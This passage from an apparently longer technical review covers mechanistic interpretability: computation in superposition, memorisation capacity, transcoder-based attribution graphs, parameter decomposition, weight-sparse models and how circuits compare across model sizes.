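In the first row, all three neurons activate correctly. In the second row, neuron 1 activates even though the text has nothing to do with law, because "French" and "dog" are both in its subset. A threshold at 0.5 still gives the right answer because the other two neurons are off. The layer saves neurons because neuron 1 also helps compute "French and dog" and "law and dog".

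How well this works depends on the probability $q$ that a given feature is an input to a neuron. Each pair of features shares about $mq^2$ neurons, and any other active feature is an input to a fraction $q$ of those. If one member of the pair is present along with $k-1$ unrelated features, the average over the shared neurons is about $(k-1)q$ instead of 0. A smaller $q$ reduces this error, but if $q$ is too small, the pair shares too few neurons for averaging to help.

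With 10,000 neurons and $q = 0.05$, each pair of features shares about 25 neurons. When three of 1,000 features are present, a threshold at 0.5 gets all 499,500 pairwise ANDs right on about 95% of inputs. Separate circuits would need about 50 times as many neurons.

Hänni and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee, which holds for every input with at most $k$ active features. For fixed $k$ and error $\varepsilon$, a width of order $\log^8 d/\varepsilon^2$ is enough. This width grows very slowly with the number of features $d$, but it is useless as an estimate for real layers because, as Shi and colleagues point out, $\log^8 d$ is already about 25 billion for a million features.

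The inputs in that proof each have their own entry. If they are in superposition too, every neuron also picks up interference from the features outside its subset, and the required width rises to order $\sqrt d$, ignoring logarithms, according to the paper's theorem. (Its abstract gives the larger figure of $d^{2/3}$.)

*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) considers a different arrangement, in which each AND has its own neuron but all the neurons read the same compressed vector. For 100,000 features with ten active, its formulas give that vector a width of roughly 1,300 to 2,200. The higher widths apply when the expected number of errors must be close to zero. This is stricter than getting every AND right on nearly all inputs, because one unusually large reading for a single feature can cause errors in many ANDs at once. These widths are similar to the 1,340 dimensions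 that an earlier formula gave for reading the features themselves. The vector can be quite narrow, but the layer reading it would need five billion neurons, one for each pair of features.

### Why computing costs more than storing

A layer of width $m$ can represent a number of sparse features that grows exponentially with $m$ by giving them nearly orthogonal directions. Adler and Shavit use a counting argument to prove that the layer can compute far fewer features than it can represent.

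They consider a network that must be able to carry out any task in a large family, with only its parameters changing from task to task. In one such family, a task is an ordered list of $d'$ different pairs of inputs, and the network has to output the AND of each pair in the listed order. Two different tasks need different parameters, since the same parameters always produce the same outputs. If the parameters contain $B$ bits in total, they have only $2^B$ possible settings, so

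$$B \geq \log_2(\text{number of tasks}).$$

Four inputs form six pairs, which gives $6 \times 5 = 30$ possible ordered lists of two outputs, so the parameters need at least five bits to distinguish them. Longer lists require on the order of $d' \log d'$ bits, because specifying which pair each output depends on takes roughly $\log d'$ bits.

A network with a fixed number of $m \times m$ weight matrices, and a fixed number of bits per parameter, has of order $m^2$ bits to work with. Setting $d' \log d'$ equal to $m^2$ gives

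$$d' = O\!\left(\frac{m^2}{\log m}\right).$$

A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix with two usable bits per parameter holds about 34 million bits, enough for at most about 1.7 million outputs at about 20 bits each. Doubling the width raises this limit about 3.6-fold, but it squares the number of directions that fit with a given overlap.

The number of parameters limits how much a network can compute, because the weights have to encode what to compute. A wider layer can compute more mainly because it has more parameters. Adding layers also adds parameters and raises this limit, so the bound in terms of width holds only for a fixed depth.

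The bound also applies only to a network that could learn any task in the family. A particular function may need many fewer neurons. The universal AND is one fixed task, so the parameters don't need to encode which pairs to compute, and the construction can use far fewer neurons than the bound would suggest for $d(d-1)/2$ outputs. But a later layer that needed a million particular ANDs would have to select them with its own weights.

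Adler and Shavit show that the limit still holds if the network is wrong on a fixed share (less than half) of a specified set of inputs, each of which activates one of the listed pairs. Their proof uses tasks that differ on many of these inputs, so one network can't compute two of them with few errors. The proof assumes that the outputs have a fixed order, and the bound is weaker without that assumption.

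They also give a construction that nearly reaches the limit, with a width of order $\sqrt{d'}\log d'$. For inputs in few ANDs, they assign each output its own random set of neurons and route both of its inputs to that set. Each neuron in the set adds the inputs and subtracts 1, and the average over the set gives the answer. Inputs in many ANDs need a different scheme, closer to the random subsets of Hänni and colleagues. The result is exact only when at most two inputs are active. Allowing $k$ active inputs multiplies the required width by about $k2^k\log d$, and with ten active inputs $k2^k$ alone is 10,240.

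### How many bits does a parameter store?

The counting argument assumes that each parameter holds a limited number of usable bits. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured this limit by training small transformers on random sequences of tokens. These sequences have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them.

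If a model assigns probability $P$ to a sequence, the sequence takes $-\log_2 P$ bits to encode using the model. The difference between this and the sequence's full information content is the number of bits memorised. Morris and colleagues increased the training data until the total memorised stopped rising, and took that maximum as the model's capacity. It averaged 3.51 bits per parameter for models trained with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 for those trained with 32-bit numbers. Doubling the precision added only 9%, so most of the extra digits were not usable for memorisation.

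Capacity also followed the parameter count much more closely than the width. From the eight-layer model of width 64 to the one of width 256, the width grew fourfold, the parameter count thirteenfold, and the 16-bit capacity nearly fifteenfold.

Other measurements give lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits per parameter for artificial facts. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), small transformers that memorised random labels stored about 0.8 bits per parameter, again roughly in proportion to their size. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) tested small sets of extra weights trained on top of finished language models and found at most 2.00 bits per parameter, on Qwen2.5-1.5B. The true capacity may be higher because training was short and the measure ignored partly learned sequences.

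These figures support the assumption that the number of usable bits per parameter is small and doesn't grow much with model size, at least for the models tested. The exact values depend on the data, the architecture and the length of training.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, Qwen3-8B could hold about 29 billion bits. If it used all of them to specify arbitrary ANDs, at about 29 bits each, it could compute around a billion. This figure is only an illustration, because the model also has to store facts, real features may need more than two inputs, and features with a regular structure may need fewer bits. Between Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-8B, the limit rises about thirteenfold, while the residual stream becomes only four times wider. The number of computed features per dimension could therefore rise with model size, although trained models may not use the extra capacity.

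### Errors that build up with depth

A network usually has to use the features it computes as inputs to later layers, which can magnify small errors. In the earlier example, the readout gave 1.33 for a feature that was present and 0.33 for one that was absent. If a later neuron takes the AND of these two readings, it gets $1.33 + 0.33 - 1 = 0.67$. The correct answer is 0, but the result is now above the threshold of 0.5. Hänni and colleagues warn that errors could grow exponentially if a network simply stacked AND layers.

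The solution is to round the readings before using them. For a single feature, two ReLU neurons can do this:

$$5\,\text{ReLU}(x - 0.4) - 5\,\text{ReLU}(x - 0.6).$$

This function turns 0.33 into 0 and 1.33 into 1. But a layer with fewer neurons than features doesn't have two neurons for each feature, so it has to do this correction in superposition too.

Hänni and colleagues reduce interference with a random code in which each neuron weights some features by 1, some by −1 and the rest by 0. If every feature is either 0 or 1, each neuron's input would be a whole number without interference. When the interference is small enough, rounding to the nearest whole number removes most of it, so later layers receive a cleaner version of the same features.

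Correction works only if the features are not too crowded. The result allows about $m^{1.5}$ features in a layer of width $m$, ignoring logarithms, far fewer than the exponential number that the layer can store. A network that alternates AND layers with correction layers can carry out an $L$-step computation in $2L$ layers and give the correct output on all but a negligible fraction of sparse inputs. Shi and colleagues note that the argument for this is a proof sketch with draft supporting material.

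Some evidence suggests that trained language models correct errors. Hänni and colleagues cite experiments on GPT-2 small in which small changes to an activation vector hardly affected the output, as if the model had rounded them away. They call this weak evidence, and a model could be insensitive to small changes for other reasons. Borobia and colleagues cite later work that reports correction specific to individual features in large language models. This is closer to what the theory predicts, because rounding should remove small errors in the features but keep the features.

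### Does training find shared solutions?

A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training may never find them. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) seemed to provide a trained example, a 50-neuron network that learned to compute $\text{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each of 100 sparse inputs between −1 and 1.

A network that used one neuron for each of 50 inputs and ignored the rest would have an average squared error of 1/12, or about 0.083, when the inputs are present. The trained network did better, which suggested that its inputs shared neurons. But Braun and colleagues already suspected that its solution relied less on sparsity than computation in superposition should, so they called it "compressed computation".

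Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the architecture. The network's inputs passed through a random embedding in 1,000 dimensions, and a residual connection carried them on to the output. Because the embedding directions were not exactly perpendicular, each output also received small amounts of the other inputs. To cancel these, the neurons had to fit

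$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) + Mx,$$

where the matrix $M$ describes the unwanted mixing. The network could therefore lower its loss by fitting part of the linear term $Mx$, without computing more than 50 ReLUs well. Its error was about 0.06, according to the forum version of that paper.

When Bhagat and colleagues set $M$ to zero, the advantage disappeared. A network trained with mixing also returned to the naive loss when they continued its training without mixing, so the mixing did more than help training find a better solution. Making $M$ larger increased the advantage up to a point. A hand-built solution based only on $M$ also beat the naive loss, but by less than the trained network did, so part of the mechanism remains unexplained.

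*Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) then removed the residual connection, which leaves a clean ReLU target, and changed the loss. The network still computed only 50 features and ignored the other 50 under the usual squared error, but under the fourth power of the error it computed all 100 about equally well, with a loss 28 times lower than the naive solution's.

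The choice of loss matters because higher powers penalise large errors more heavily. Suppose a network can either drop half of its features, which gives an error of 1 on half of its outputs and none on the rest, or share neurons among all of them, which gives an error of 0.75 on every output. Dropping features gives a lower average squared error (0.50 versus 0.56), but sharing neurons gives a lower average fourth power of the error (0.32 versus 0.50). In the experiment, every tested power above 2, from 2.5 to 8, led to a shared solution.

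The trained network gave each feature a code of five to seven neurons, and each neuron took part in the codes of 10 to 12 features. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim put one feature's activation values on another feature's neurons, the strongest output was always the second feature. A feature's identity therefore depended on which neurons were active, not on their exact values. Given the codes, they could also replace all the weights with a formula that had three adjustable numbers, and the loss rose by just 13%.

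This is good evidence of a shared code in that network. The code resembles the random subsets in the universal AND construction, but the task is simpler because each output depends on a single input. The network's outputs are also consistently too small, which limits interference on absent features.

Networks trained to combine features have learned other solutions. In *Compressed Computation* (2025), Newgas trained networks on the universal AND and found dense circuits, unlike the sparse random subsets of Hänni and colleagues. The forum post *Computation in Superposition* describes a network with six neurons that learned to recognise eight athletes from their separate first and last names. Some neurons each responded to several athletes and contributed evidence for a match, as in a shared code. Others worked in pairs, using a method that doesn't need superposition.

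The trick gives each first name a number and the matching last name its negative. "Peyton" might be 2 and "Manning" −2, while "Babe" is 1 and "Ruth" −1. "Peyton Manning" adds up to 0, but "Peyton Ruth" adds up to 1. Two neurons, one for positive sums and one for negative, can detect mismatched names for any number of athletes. But their outputs don't identify the athlete, so a later layer could not use them to look up the athlete's sport.

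It is therefore still unclear whether language models compute many features with shared neurons. Language models are trained on the log probability of the next token, not on squared or fourth-power error, and the toy models don't show which kind of solution that loss tends to produce.

### Readable combinations that a model may not use

Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights lets a linear probe read the AND of every pair of features. So if a probe can read an AND from a trained layer, training may not have produced it.

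To see why, take neurons with no offset, whose weights on two features are random draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. For a given pair, sort the neurons by whether the two weights have the same sign. Their average outputs are as follows when no other feature is active:

| Features present | Neurons with same-sign weights | Neurons with opposite-sign weights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
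| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only one | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

Subtracting one average from the other and dividing by 0.47 therefore gives the AND. Other active features add noise, but averaging over more neurons reduces it. The XOR of two features, which is 1 when exactly one is present, is then readable too, because it equals

$$x_1 + x_2 - 2\,(x_1 \text{ AND } x_2).$$

This is a weighted sum, so a linear probe can compute it from any layer where the two features and their AND are readable.

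In the 2024 forum post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, Marks reported something similar in a trained model. Linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B could detect whether a statement met exactly one of two conditions, such as beginning with "Alice:" and containing the word "not". The model has no obvious use for this combination.

Random weights alone don't seem to explain that result. When Marks shuffled the model's weights, the XOR probe's accuracy fell to at most 75%. A probe can reach that score by checking whether at least one condition holds, which is right in three of the four cases. One commenter suggested that the XOR is a by-product of interference between useful computations. If the model represents "Alice" slightly differently depending on whether "not" is present, a probe can detect the difference. Another commenter tried a similar test on a different model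 and got at most 75% for the XOR, although probes for the separate features scored above 90%, so the effect may not be general.

Researchers also train a probe's weights specifically to find the combination, an advantage the model's own layers may lack. Showing that the model uses an AND or XOR therefore requires an intervention, just as showing that it uses an SAE latent does. Hänni and colleagues add that some SAE latents may describe combinations that are present in the activations but that no later layer reads.

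## How are features linked into circuits, and do circuits change with model size?

To explain how a model gets from a prompt to its next token, a researcher needs to know which features affect which others, as well as what the features are. SAE latents are hard to connect because an MLP layer usually lies between them. Its neurons are nonlinear, so the effect of one latent on a later one depends on everything else that is active. Researchers have responded by replacing the MLP layers with something simpler, splitting up the model's weights, and training models that have few connections.

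### Replacing the MLP layers

A transcoder takes the same input as an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output using sparse latents. Each latent computes a weighted sum of the input, applies a threshold and writes along a fixed direction, so no dense nonlinear layer separates one latent from the next. Shi and colleagues cite an early comparison in which transcoders matched or beat SAEs on GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, and the gap widened with model size.

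Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If $z^{\ell'}$ holds the values of the latents at layer $\ell'$, the predicted output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat y^{\,\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, z^{\ell'}.$$

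Training a cross-layer transcoder minimises the squared error at all layers plus a sparsity penalty. Its extra connections between layers shorten the explanation, because the same feature often appears in several successive layers of a model. On a prompt about Copenhagen, ordinary per-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen latents, which the cross-layer transcoder merged into latents at the first layer.

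Ameisen and colleagues trained these transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they replaced all the MLPs of the 18-layer model at once, the most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts. The match was this low partly because the test left out easy tokens, but also because errors in early layers affect all later layers.

To study a single prompt, they therefore hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run, and at each token and layer they add an error term equal to whatever the transcoder got wrong. The error terms guarantee that the outputs match the original exactly, so the match is not evidence that the latents are right.

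### Computing one edge

With attention and normalisation held fixed, everything between two latents is linear. The effect of a source latent $s$ on a target latent $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = z_s \sum_{\ell} e_t \cdot \big(P_\ell\, w_s^{\ell}\big),$$

where $z_s$ is the value of the source, $w_s^{\ell}$ is the direction it writes at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the direction that the target reads. The matrix $P_\ell$ carries a vector from the source's token to the target's, through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. The sum runs over the layers at which the source writes before the target reads.

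In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, the model continues the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". A stream of width 2 with invented numbers can show how an edge works. A latent for "Digital" has value 4 and writes $(1, 0)$ at one layer. An attention head at the last token gives "Digital" a weight of 0.5, and its matrix turns $(1, 0)$ into $(0, 1)$, so $(0, 0.5)$ arrives for each unit of the "Digital" latent's value. A latent for "say D" reads along $(0.2, 0.8)$, which gives 0.4 per unit. The edge from "Digital" to "say D" is therefore $4 \times 0.4 = 1.6$.

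Suppose the "say D" latent gets 1.6 from the "Digital" latent, −0.3 from another latent, and 0.5 from an error term. The total is 1.8, so with a threshold of 1 the latent is active. Without the "Digital" latent, the total would be 0.2 and "say D" would be inactive.

### Pruning and checking the graph

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the important ones, the method takes absolute values and divides each by the total going into the same node. In the example, "Digital" supplies 1.6 of 2.4, or 67%. If "say D" in turn supplies 30% of the input to the output token "DAG", this path gives "Digital" an influence of 20%. If $N$ is the matrix of these shares, adding up the paths of every length gives

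$$N + N^2 + N^3 + \dots = (I - N)^{-1} - I.$$

Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and edges about 500-fold. They then manually group latents with the same function, such as three latents for the word "digital" in different cases and contexts.

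The graph is a hypothesis that can be tested by changing latents in the original model. For "36+59=", the graph for Haiku has one set of paths for the last digit and another for the approximate size of the answer. Suppressing the latents for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 but kept the tens digit. Suppressing the latents for the 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected if the model had added 6 to 6. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first latent.

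### What attribution graphs leave out

The largest omission is how attention patterns form. In the worked edge, the weight of 0.5 on "Digital" is taken as given, so the graph shows what information the head moved but not why the head attended to that word. For some prompts, the attention pattern is exactly what needs explaining. Haiku answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph showed that the answer came from a latent for tokens that follow "(B)", but not how the model had identified 1945 as correct.

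In July 2025, Anthropic's interpretability research site, the Transformer Circuits Thread, published a method that explains attention patterns through pairs of features, one at the token that attends and one at the token it attends to. The resulting circuits are usually complicated because the computation is often spread over several attention heads.

Error terms also have no incoming edges, so a path traced back to one stops there. When a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the graph could not show what had led Haiku to refuse.

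Researchers measure this problem with two scores, described in *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026). Completeness is the average share of a node's input that comes from nodes other than error terms, with more weight on influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence from the prompt to the output that travels along paths with no error terms. If latents supply 80% of the input at each of three steps, completeness is 0.80 but the replacement score is $0.8^3 = 0.51$. The best of the four designs compared in that paper scored 0.90 for completeness and 0.62 for replacement.

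Graphs also show only active latents. For example, Haiku has latents for being unable to answer. When it recognises a name, other latents suppress them, so they don't appear in the graph.

A graph can have few error terms and still describe the wrong mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues made small changes to the 18-layer model and to its replacement model. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew over further layers. The forum post *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* (2026) gives one reason. In a toy model that computes its answer in several steps, cross-layer transcoders sometimes replaced the chain of steps with a sum of single steps. The sparsity penalty encourages this because one latent that writes the results of two steps can incur a smaller penalty than two latents.

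It is also unclear how many latents correspond to parts of the original MLP. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that many latents were near copies of single neurons. Among equally wide transcoders for Gemma 3, the share of these latents rose from 3.6% in the 1B model to 17.7% in the 27B model. In the late layers of the 27B model, they accounted for 83% of latent activity. Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute the trend to the growing number of neurons, so it doesn't show that neurons became cleaner. The remaining latents varied more between training runs and were poor matches for the MLP's response to small changes, although many had sensible meanings.

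### Why not read the weights directly?

An attribution graph describes one prompt. A description that held for every prompt would have to use the virtual weights between latents. Many of those are interference weights, which are strong connections that serve no purpose, like the earlier one from "IN" to "utions". Olah and colleagues say they study single prompts mainly to avoid these weights.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson measured how much of a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters consists of interference weights. They replaced the model's MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 latents and multiplied out the paths between tokens, positions, latents and outputs. This gave about 331 million virtual weights, more than a hundred times the number of parameters, because each pair of these elements had its own weight instead of sharing the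 narrow residual stream.

They scored each weight by its effectiveness and its helpfulness. Effectiveness estimates how much a weight changes the model's predictions. For a weight that adds $a$ to the score of one token with probability $p$, it is $\tfrac12 a^2 p(1-p)$, averaged over text. Adding 2 to a token's score gives 0.5 if the token's probability is one half, but 0.0002 if it is one in ten thousand. This is why the large weight to "utions" does little. Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when the weight is ablated, so it is negative for a weight that makes predictions worse.

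A weight's size predicted either score poorly. Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. The most effective weights were nearly all helpful. Removing the least effective 70% of weights raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing the least effective 85% raised it by less than 0.1.

That still leaves about 50 million weights to explain in a model of 2.9 million parameters. In a random sample, 48% of the weights were helpful on average, so better filtering wouldn't make the description short. Turner, Wu and Batson conclude that the units are probably wrong, and that the same model might look sparse if described in terms of units such as languages or parts of speech.

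They studied only one model, so the effect of size has to be predicted from theory. If directions were random, the typical weight between unrelated features would shrink as $1/\sqrt{m}$, from about 0.06 at this model's width of 256 to 0.016 at a width of 4,096. But with ten million features at the larger width, the strongest accidental weight would be about 0.13, eight times the typical one. Interference weights would typically be weaker in the larger model, but there would be far more of them to sort through.

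### Splitting the weights into parts

Another approach leaves the activations alone and looks for parts in the weights. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top} + \Delta.$$

Each piece, or subcomponent, reads along one direction $v_c$ and writes along another, $u_c$. The subcomponents and the remainder $\Delta$ add up exactly to the matrix. The matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can handle features in superposition.

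For each token, a second network gives every subcomponent an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies each subcomponent by a factor $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1. An important subcomponent has to stay on, while an unimportant one can be on, off or anything in between. Let $D(m)$ be the difference between the model's original predictions and its predictions with these factors, measured by KL divergence. In outline, training minimises

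$$\lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}_m[D(m)] + \lambda_2 \max_m D(m) + \lambda_3 \sum_c g_c^{\,p} + \lambda_4 F + \lambda_5 \|\Delta\|^2.$$

The first term uses random factors, and the second uses the most damaging factors that a search can find. The third keeps the number of important subcomponents small. The term $F$ penalises subcomponents that are important on many tokens, which discourages merging unrelated ones. The last term keeps the remainder small.

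The adversarial term matters because the effects of parts treated as unimportant can cancel out. If subcomponent A raises a token's score by 1 and B lowers it by 1, ablating both changes nothing, so a test that ablates all the unimportant parts at once could mark both as unnecessary. Ablating either one alone changes the score, so the adversarial test counts both as necessary.

Random ablation detects this for a single pair but is poor at detecting many small effects. Suppose 100 supposedly unimportant subcomponents each change a score by 0.1, half upwards and half downwards. Ablating them by random factors typically changes the score by about 0.3, but an adversary that ablates only those with downward effects changes it by 5.

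Braun and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. Of the 38,912 subcomponents they allowed, 9,972 were ever used, and an average of 205 were important at each token. When they allowed between half and four times as many, the number in use stayed about the same, whereas the number of transcoder latents in use kept growing. The adversarial test helps here too, because if training split one part into many narrow copies and marked only one as important, the test could still switch on the others together, which would spoil the output.

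This count levels off, unlike the counts from earlier attempts to count features, but it counts pieces of computation rather than features, and nobody has yet compared it across a range of large models. The decomposition is also far from exact. With only the important subcomponents switched on, the loss was 2.94 instead of 2.71, and the original model had already reached 2.94 after about 12% of its training. The predictions held up fairly well against 20 steps of adversarial search but not against 160.

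The method also splits attention weights, so it provides evidence about whether heads are the right units. Most of the subcomponents that determine where the model attends had weights in all six heads of their layer. This alone is only suggestive, but Braun and colleagues also traced particular behaviours, such as attending to the previous token, across several heads.

### Training models with few connections

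Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, avoided the problem by training small models on Python code with most weights set to zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries in every weight matrix, about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many neurons.

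They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit, meaning the smallest set of units that still performed well when the others were held at their average values. These circuits had about one sixteenth as many edges as those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. The quotation-mark circuit needed 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another identifies which kind it is, and an attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and the second to copy its type.

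A small circuit can make a model's mistakes predictable. One model computes how many brackets to close by averaging a signal for open brackets over the text so far. The average falls as a list gets longer. This implies that the model will close too few brackets on long nested lists, and it does. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests that they use a similar method.

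The effect of model size on circuits depends on what stays fixed. Making a model of a given size sparser gave simpler circuits but worse predictions. When Gao and colleagues made the model wider and kept the number of nonzero weights the same, the circuits became simpler and the predictions improved. The wider model has fewer connections per neuron and more possible places for them. This resembles the argument that superposition occurs because models have too few dimensions for their features, but an ordinary model gains connections as it grows, so the result doesn't imply that its circuits get simpler.

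Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Turner, Wu and Batson mention a replication by Drori in which small, readable circuits could still misrepresent the model's computation. However, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

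### The same algorithm in different heads

Most comparisons between model sizes use older and coarser circuits, whose nodes are whole attention heads and MLP layers. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) traced such circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points in training. One task was to continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In a known circuit for this task, some heads detect that "John" is repeated, others then steer attention away from it, and a last group copies the remaining name.

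All the models with at least 160 million parameters used roughly this algorithm. To measure each step, Tigges and colleagues compared the effect of ablating the expected heads with that of ablating every head that could have contributed. The expected heads generally accounted for more than half of the effect, and for over 70% at the last step. The models differed slightly, in that the 160-million-parameter model lacked one type of head for detecting repeats.

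The heads themselves were less stable. In that model, one head began copying names after 4 billion tokens of training and suddenly stopped at 30 billion, but other heads took over and performance held steady. A circuit diagram showing particular heads can therefore become outdated even if the algorithm stays the same.

Different circuit diagrams may not reflect a difference in the model. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 sequence-copying circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using common words for some circuits and rare words for others. The circuits looked different, but each worked about as well on the words that weren't used to extract it. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most circuits recovered at least 99% of the performance. Repeating the search on the same kind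 of words also gave different circuits. As a check, they trained small models that used two mechanisms, and the same tests detected the difference.

These tasks are easy enough for small models, which makes it more likely that the algorithm will stay the same. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied a task that only a large model could do. On multiple-choice questions, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model picked the right letter 68% of the time, while the 7-billion-parameter version scored 26%, about the same as guessing. The smaller model did somewhat better when the test scored the text of the answers, so it had some of the knowledge but couldn't turn it into a letter. A study of that model could not have found the circuit for choosing the letter. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that the ability appears only in larger models because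 such questions are rare in the training data, not because the task is hard.

"Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?" examined how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, answers multiple-choice questions. It found 45 attention heads and MLP layers that supplied 80% of the positive direct effect on the correct letter. Some heads attended to the correct letter and copied it, apparently by using its position in the list. When random letters replaced A to D, that explanation covered only part of what the heads did. The main parts of a circuit could be found in a model of this size, but it was much harder to work out what information they carried.

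Ameisen and colleagues used transcoders to compare addition in the 18-layer model and Haiku in finer detail. The algorithm was much the same in both, with similar families of addition latents, but the smaller model's latents were less precise. The smaller model was also slightly less accurate on two-digit sums, at 98.6% against Haiku's 100%.

### Do circuits get larger?

Whether circuits change with model size depends on how much of the behaviour they have to explain. Tigges and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit that recovered at least 80% of performance, and found that larger models needed more nodes. The correlation between model size and circuit size ranged from 0.6 to 0.9 across four tasks.

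*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) counted only the main heads for induction, which means continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. The number showed no upward trend:

| Model | Induction heads | All heads |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million | 3–6 | 144 |
| Pythia, 410 million | 11 | 384 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 3 | 128 |
| OLMo, 1 billion | 3 | 256 |
| OLMoE, 1 billion active of 7 billion | 4 | 256 |

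These models cover a narrow range, and the larger Pythia model has a third as many heads as the smaller one. Still, the two studies are compatible if a few heads account for most of a circuit's effect at every size and larger models add more heads with minor effects.

A circuit can also grow while its share of the model shrinks. Suppose a circuit uses 30% of the edges in a small model and 3% of those in a larger model with 60 times as many. The circuit's share falls tenfold, but its number of edges rises sixfold.

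Bayat Makou and colleagues found that a common way of testing circuits overstates how small they can be. Many studies select certain connections between components but leave on every outgoing connection of the components involved. This raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

### Unexplained error and cost

For attribution graphs, the closest thing to a size comparison is between the largest transcoders that Ameisen and colleagues trained for their two models:

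| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | 10 million | 30 million |
| Active latents per token | 88 | 235 |
| Unexplained error | 11.5% | 21.7% |
| Training tokens | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |

The transcoder for Haiku left almost twice as much unexplained as the smaller model's, even though it had three times as many latents and nearly three times as many active. This fits the earlier finding that larger models need larger dictionaries, but the comparison covers only one pair of models, and the researchers set the sparsity penalty differently for each.

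Training time also rises quickly with model size. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million latents for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model would take about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor. For the 9-billion-parameter model, with 5 million latents and three times as much training data, they estimate 3,844 hours, which is 18 times as long for a model about four times the size. Deeper models take longer because each latent needs a separate direction for every later layer. With a fixed number of latents per layer, doubling the number of layers roughly quadruples the number of directions to learn.

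Open-source tools have made smaller versions practical to train. *CLT-Forge* (2026) describes training one for Llama-3.2-1B, with 65,536 latents per layer, in 17 hours on eight H100s. But computing is only part of the work. Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, and a person has to label and group them for each new prompt. Even in the weight-sparse models, where the circuits are unusually small, Gao and colleagues needed about a day of a researcher's time for each circuit they interpreted by hand.

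## How can a claim that a model combines internal operations be tested?

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would probably place Dallas in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. The model may do the same internally, in one pass through its layers, or it may have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. The correct answer doesn't show which it did. A circuit diagram with a node labelled "Texas" doesn't show this either, because the node might have no effect on the answer.

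### The claim and its rivals

A model can combine operations in two ways. In a chain, it computes A and uses A to compute B. In a join, it computes A and B separately and uses both. The Dallas question could involve a chain from the city to the state and a join between the state and the request for a capital.

Let $C$ be the city in the prompt, $S$ the state that the model represents internally, $R$ the request for a capital, and $Y$ the answer. An arrow means that changing the item on the left can change the item on the right. The accounts then differ in what should happen if a researcher changes $S$ from Texas to California but leaves "Dallas" in the prompt:

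| Account | Causal graph | Answer after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Two steps | C → S, then S and R → Y | Sacramento |
| Memorised shortcut | C and R → Y | There is no S to change |
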